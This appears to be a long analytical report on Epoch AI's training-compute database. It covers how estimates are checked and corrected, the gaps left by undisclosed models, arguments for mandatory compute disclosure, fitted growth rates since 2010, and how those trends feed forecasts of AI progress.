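Comparing a value with others from the same year is a sensible way to catch a misplaced decimal point. It is less useful for catching a wrong value that fits the trend. It also means that a model that really is unusual will get more scrutiny than an ordinary one.

People reported errors by commenting on the cell, explaining the problem and ideally suggesting a better value. Staff decided which value was right and updated the cell. If they knew a value was wrong but had no replacement, they marked the whole entry "Wrong", a status Epoch added in July 2023. Staff typically used a separate "Exclude" field, documented in January 2024, for the smaller members of a model family. Both settings hid an entry from the view of notable models without deleting it.

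The notes are probably the most useful safeguard for outside readers, who can use them to redo the arithmetic and email Epoch AI if they find a mistake. The guide told contributors to record each calculation and the page or table each number came from, and to link to a separate notebook if the calculation was long. By November 2026, Epoch AI had such notes for 1,690 of the 3,731 models.

Epoch has published an error rate for at least one field, number format, which a language model fills in. On a test set of 192 models, 4% of the answers were wrong. Epoch's changelogs cover only fields and definitions, so they don't record corrections to compute or parameter values. To find out whether Epoch has revised a particular estimate, a researcher would have to compare saved copies of the data.

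### The models without an estimate

Only 38% of the models in the database had a value for training compute in November 2026. Some of the gaps are temporary, because Epoch AI often adds a model first and works out its compute later. But missing information has been a problem among large models for years. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have exceeded that level but lacked confirmed training details. In mid-2025 Epoch listed 33 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. It gave no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

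All three methods are hard to apply to the newest models. Developers often keep the parameter count and hardware secret, and many of the models are reasoning models, for which Epoch doesn't use benchmark scores. Partial disclosures may be too vague to help much. Epoch AI mentions developers who report only "months" of training or "trillions" of datapoints.

In December 2026, Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler (2026) called for AI companies to be required to publish the compute they use to train their models, in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article for Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts Epoch's figures. In a summary of the article, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) reported that half of the models were missing from the publisher's compute chart because they had no estimate. None of the leading models on its timeline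 had a compute figure from its developer, and almost all of those from the past year lacked even a rough estimate.

They mainly argue that the public needs to know how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. More compute requires chip factories, data centres and electricity supply, which take years to build, so progress that depends on it could slow down. Better methods face fewer physical limits and could bring sudden advances, leaving governments little time to react. Without compute figures for the newest models, outsiders can't tell how much each contributes. They also think companies could easily publish these figures, since they already have them. Ritchie adds that companies need them for reports to regulators.

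The article warns that Epoch's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more, which is true of Speculative entries, but many estimates are much more accurate. Its stronger criticism concerns the missing models, which have no estimates to improve.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measurement of how the company allocates its compute. This could help account for the experiments that Epoch's column leaves out, but it doesn't measure the compute used to train a particular model.

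One objection to mandatory disclosure, raised in a reader's comment on Ritchie's summary, is that companies may count FLOP differently. The reader added that operations on older and newer chips aren't equivalent. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which proposes seven principles for accounting standards, says that deciding which activities to count is a key challenge. Epoch has raised a similar question about synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces. If a large model generates the data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

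The objection is a good reason to define the figure before requiring companies to disclose it, especially because including experiments could multiply the total several times. It is a weaker reason for companies not to disclose the figure at all. Counting a multiply-and-add as one operation instead of two changes the result by a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty of a Speculative estimate, and a company can easily state which convention it used.

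## From the records to growth rates and AI timelines

To get a growth rate from the database, researchers plot each model's publication date against the logarithm of its training compute. Steady growth multiplies compute by the same factor every year, which makes a straight line on this kind of plot. They then use regression to find the line that fits the points best:

log10(training compute) = a + b × date in years

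The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that compute gains in a year. It converts into the two figures that most publications give:

yearly growth factor = 10^b

doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) / b, or about 3.6 / b

A slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year is therefore growth of about 4x a year, or a doubling every six months.

### The three trends of 2022

In their 2022 paper on 123 systems, Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines to three groups. Compute doubled every 21.3 months in the 19 systems from 1952 to 2010, which roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months in "regular-scale" models. It doubled every 9.9 months in the third group, which consisted of 16 unusually large models beginning with the Go-playing system AlphaGo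 in late 2015.

The team measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random resamples of their models, multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, and refitted the line each time. The middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 17.0 to 29.3 months for the early period, 4.3 to 9.0 for regular-scale models and 7.7 to 17.1 for large ones. Vision and language models followed similar trends when the team fitted them separately, but game-playing systems showed no consistent trend.

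Some of the grouping was a matter of judgement. The team compared each model with others published around the same time and dropped those more than two standard deviations below the average (on the logarithmic scale). Models at least 0.76 standard deviations above it counted as large-scale. For both rules, they first picked out the models by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their choice. In one check, lowering the upper threshold to 0.54 expanded the large-scale group from 20 models to 32 but only changed its doubling time from 10.3 months to 11.6, so the growth rate is fairly robust to the cutoff. The team expressed little confidence that the large models were a separate group at all.

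Earlier analyses had found very different growth rates. Amodei and Hernandez estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had since stalled, with a doubling time of over two years, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

Sevilla and colleagues nearly reproduced the 3.4-month figure by fitting one line to all their models from September 2012 to December 2017, which gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. They thought that either a single trend had slowed after 2017, or the first large-scale models had made growth look faster by entering the sample near the end of the period. They preferred the second, because company spending had jumped at that time and the single trend had failed to predict what came next. That explanation also accounts for Lyzhov's result, which starts from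 the exceptionally large AlphaGo Zero.

### Revisions since 2022

By May 2024, the number of compute estimates for notable models since 2010 had risen from 98 to 333. With the larger sample, Epoch AI found that compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year, close to its earlier result. Data after February 2022 gave 4.4x, but the 90% interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, so two years of data were far too little to show whether the growth rate had changed.

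The estimate for the largest models changed much more, partly because Epoch replaced the 0.76 threshold with its top-10 rule. For 2010 to May 2024, the old rule would have given growth of 3.7x a year, while the new one gave 5.3x. Epoch also found strong evidence that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, to about 4.2x a year. This figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers it to 3.3x.

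Language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017, but Epoch attributed much of this to catching up with larger systems in other fields. After they caught up, around mid-2020, the largest ones grew about 5x a year. The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, is also 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. A summary that Epoch AI had online in September gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

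| Analysis | Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | 15 systems, 2012–2018 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | largest models, 2018–2020 | under 1.4x | over 24 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | large-scale, 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | notable, 2010–2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
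| Epoch AI, May 2024 | top 10, 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

The size of the frontier group has little effect on the growth rate. In a separate analysis of what drives growth, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in slope between the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models. For its 2024 update, Epoch tried every cutoff from 5 to 20, and growth stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x. Its recent change from the top 10 to the top 5 should therefore make little difference.

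### The 2022 trends as forecasts

The 2022 growth rates can now be tested against later models. The following calculation uses the paper's numbers, but Epoch did not publish it. The large-scale trend line ended at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in January 2022. If extended 42 months to July 2025, it reaches 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP with a doubling time of 9.9 months, or 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP with a doubling time of 5.7 months.

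Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released that month. That is 33 times the slower forecast and about four times the faster one. Even a doubling every 7.7 months, the fast end of the paper's interval for large models, gives only 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Grok 4 is a harsh test, because a trend line runs through the middle of a group and Grok 4 was the largest known model. The estimate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI based it largely on xAI's public statements, which it described as often vague, and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up from Grok-3. But other models also exceeded the slower forecast. In a mid-2025 list, Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 and Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The apparent slowdown among large models in 2022, which Sevilla and colleagues had warned might be noise, was a poor guide to the next three years.

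The 3.4-month doubling time was even less accurate, overestimating growth instead of underestimating it. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 gives a model trained with about 9 × 10^28 FLOP by July 2025, nearly 200 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

Epoch ran a similar test in its 2024 update. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That range contains Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25, but Epoch had fitted the growth rates to data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, it got 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier ones. Those rates put the largest model of March 2023 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the GPT-4 estimate but is a wide range for a forecast of less than three years.

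### What forecasters add to the data

The forecast that draws most directly on the database is probably the one Epoch AI published in May 2025 of how many notable models will exceed various compute thresholds. Regulators use such thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Epoch took several inputs from its records:

- the number of notable models with compute estimates, which had grown by 18% a year since 2010
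- the number with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, which had grown by 11% a year
- the way compute was spread across models of different sizes
- the overall growth in training compute, which it put at 4.6x a year

Epoch then added assumptions about money and hardware. In the median scenario, the cost of the largest training cluster rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Epoch had first used $300 billion but lowered the figure after checking how much electricity all the projected training would need. It also asked 13 of its staff for forecasts and chose scenarios that roughly matched those forecasts.

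The median scenario has about 10 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 a year later and 235 by 2030. The conservative scenario has 61 by 2030, and the aggressive one has 528. By July 2025 Epoch had published estimates above 10^26 FLOP for three models (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4). The forecast has been hard to score since then because a low count could mean either that developers trained fewer large models or that they disclosed too little for Epoch to estimate them.

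Epoch also tested its method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above each of four thresholds in 2024 and was off by an average of 5 models. Using data up to 2019, it was off by an average of 8.5. But these tests extrapolated the compute trend directly and didn't test the investment assumptions behind the forecast to 2030.

Forecasts of when AI will reach human-level or transformative capability need much more than the database. *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra that predates the database, projected when developers would have enough compute to match an estimate based on the human brain. Its median date was around 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, reports that both compute and algorithms have progressed faster than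 Cotra assumed. Analyses that put newer trend data into such models now give central estimates around 2030.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Its inputs include falling hardware costs, more efficient training and the rate at which AI can replace human researchers. A record of past training runs can help estimate the compute inputs to such a model, but it provides little evidence about how quickly AI will replace researchers. This is a serious limitation because, according to Sarma and colleagues, disagreements about the speed of automation largely determine whether people expect a gradual or rapid transition.

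A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive that is based on the database depends on three assumptions: that the models with compute estimates represent the frontier, that growth in their compute will continue, and that more compute makes models more capable.

### Whether the sample represents the frontier

Most of the newest leading models have no compute estimate. If developers withheld compute figures for large and small training runs alike, the gaps would make the growth rate less certain without biasing it. But if they mainly withhold figures for their largest runs, the fitted line will be too flat. It could also be too steep if the companies that spend the most are the most eager to say so. Comparing the top 5, 10 and 15 models can't show which of these is happening, because the comparison includes only models with estimates.

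In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest known to Epoch. If training compute had grown 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth had slowed or someone had trained a much larger model without disclosing enough to estimate its training compute.

Developers had the hardware for larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one Microsoft site could do around 70 such runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train. Using Epoch's figure for GPT-4, those 70 runs would total about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times Grok 4's total. The estimate is good evidence against a shortage of chips, but it doesn't show that anyone used the whole site for a single model.

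Errors in the estimates also affect forecasts, by an amount that depends on how the forecaster uses them. A Speculative entry may be off by a factor of about 30, and at 5x a year, compute takes 2.1 years to grow that much (log 30 / log 5). A forecast that starts from one such entry could therefore be wrong by about two years for that reason alone.

The effect on a fitted trend is usually smaller. Suppose 30 models are spread evenly over six years and lie exactly on a line of 5x annual growth. If the estimate for the last model is 30 times too high, the fitted growth rate rises to about 5.6x. With only 10 models, it rises to 6.6x. The same error for a model exactly in the middle of the period would raise the whole line slightly and leave the slope unchanged.

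Independent errors tend to cancel as the number of models grows, but shared errors don't. If every estimate is twice the true value, the slope is still right, but with growth of 5x a year the line reaches any given level of compute about five months too early. The slope is wrong when errors change over time. If estimates are accurate at the start of a six-year period and drift steadily to three times too high by the end, true growth of 5x a year will look like 6x. Such drift is plausible because Epoch has had to rely more on indirect methods as developers disclose less. The 2022 bootstrap varied each estimate independently, so its intervals don't allow for this drift.

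### Whether growth will continue

People have predicted a slowdown before. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extrapolated training costs from the 3.4-month doubling time and concluded that such growth was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right that compute could not keep doubling that fast, but it still grew quickly for several more years.

There are now more specific reasons to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's analysis of the largest models since 2018 attributes the growth in their training compute to more chips (1.69x a year), longer training (1.53x) and faster chips (1.41x). Training time can't keep growing for long, because runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money. Epoch AI expects frontier language models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. It estimates that training time for language models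 has grown by 1.4x a year since 2020. Without that increase, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x, though developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

The supply of chips may be a tighter limit. According to Epoch's dashboard, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5x a year, only half the growth rate of frontier training compute. Leading companies can increase their compute faster than the total supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on total production. Speeding up production would be difficult because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

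The effect on timelines could be large. If some capability needs 1,000 times as much compute as today's largest run, developers will reach it in 4.3 years if compute grows 5x a year and in 7.5 years if it grows 2.5x. In May 2025, Epoch forecast that power and chip supplies would probably allow growth to continue at historical rates until 2030. In its median scenario, training notable models would take around 50 gigawatts by then, about half the power it expected AI to use worldwide.

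### Whether more compute means more capability

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. GPT-5 is the best-known exception, as it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put the amount needed to continue that pattern at 10^27 FLOP.

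Epoch AI attributed this to improvements in post-training. As a rough illustration, it compared a model that used $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with one that reached the same performance using $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but this would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed. The models that set the compute trend were often not the most capable. Epoch noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, even though the largest training runs were growing by 5x a year.

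Epoch expected this to be temporary. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and developers would then have to increase the whole budget to keep improving. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 but has not published the compute figure needed to check this prediction.

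AI capabilities have also begun improving faster without a matching change in the compute trend. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computation used to answer questions. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

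Many forecasters treat better methods as extra compute. If algorithms improve enough to halve the compute needed for a given result, the effect is the same as doubling the compute. Estimates of this progress range from 1.8x to 5.3x a year, according to Epoch's threshold forecast. Multiplied by 5x annual growth in actual compute, that gives 9x to 27x growth in effective compute a year. A 1,000-fold gain would take 3.1 years at the slower rate and 2.1 at the faster. This answers the objection in principle, but the database doesn't measure algorithmic progress, so forecasters have to get the number elsewhere.

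Algorithmic progress may not be steady either. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Steady growth in compute would be unlikely to produce such a sudden change, so either OpenAI's training runs grew much faster than the public trend or its methods improved sharply.

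*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that contained the data, proposed comparing developers by loss. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, but Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), pointed out that it covers only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributed much of that gain to reinforcement learning.
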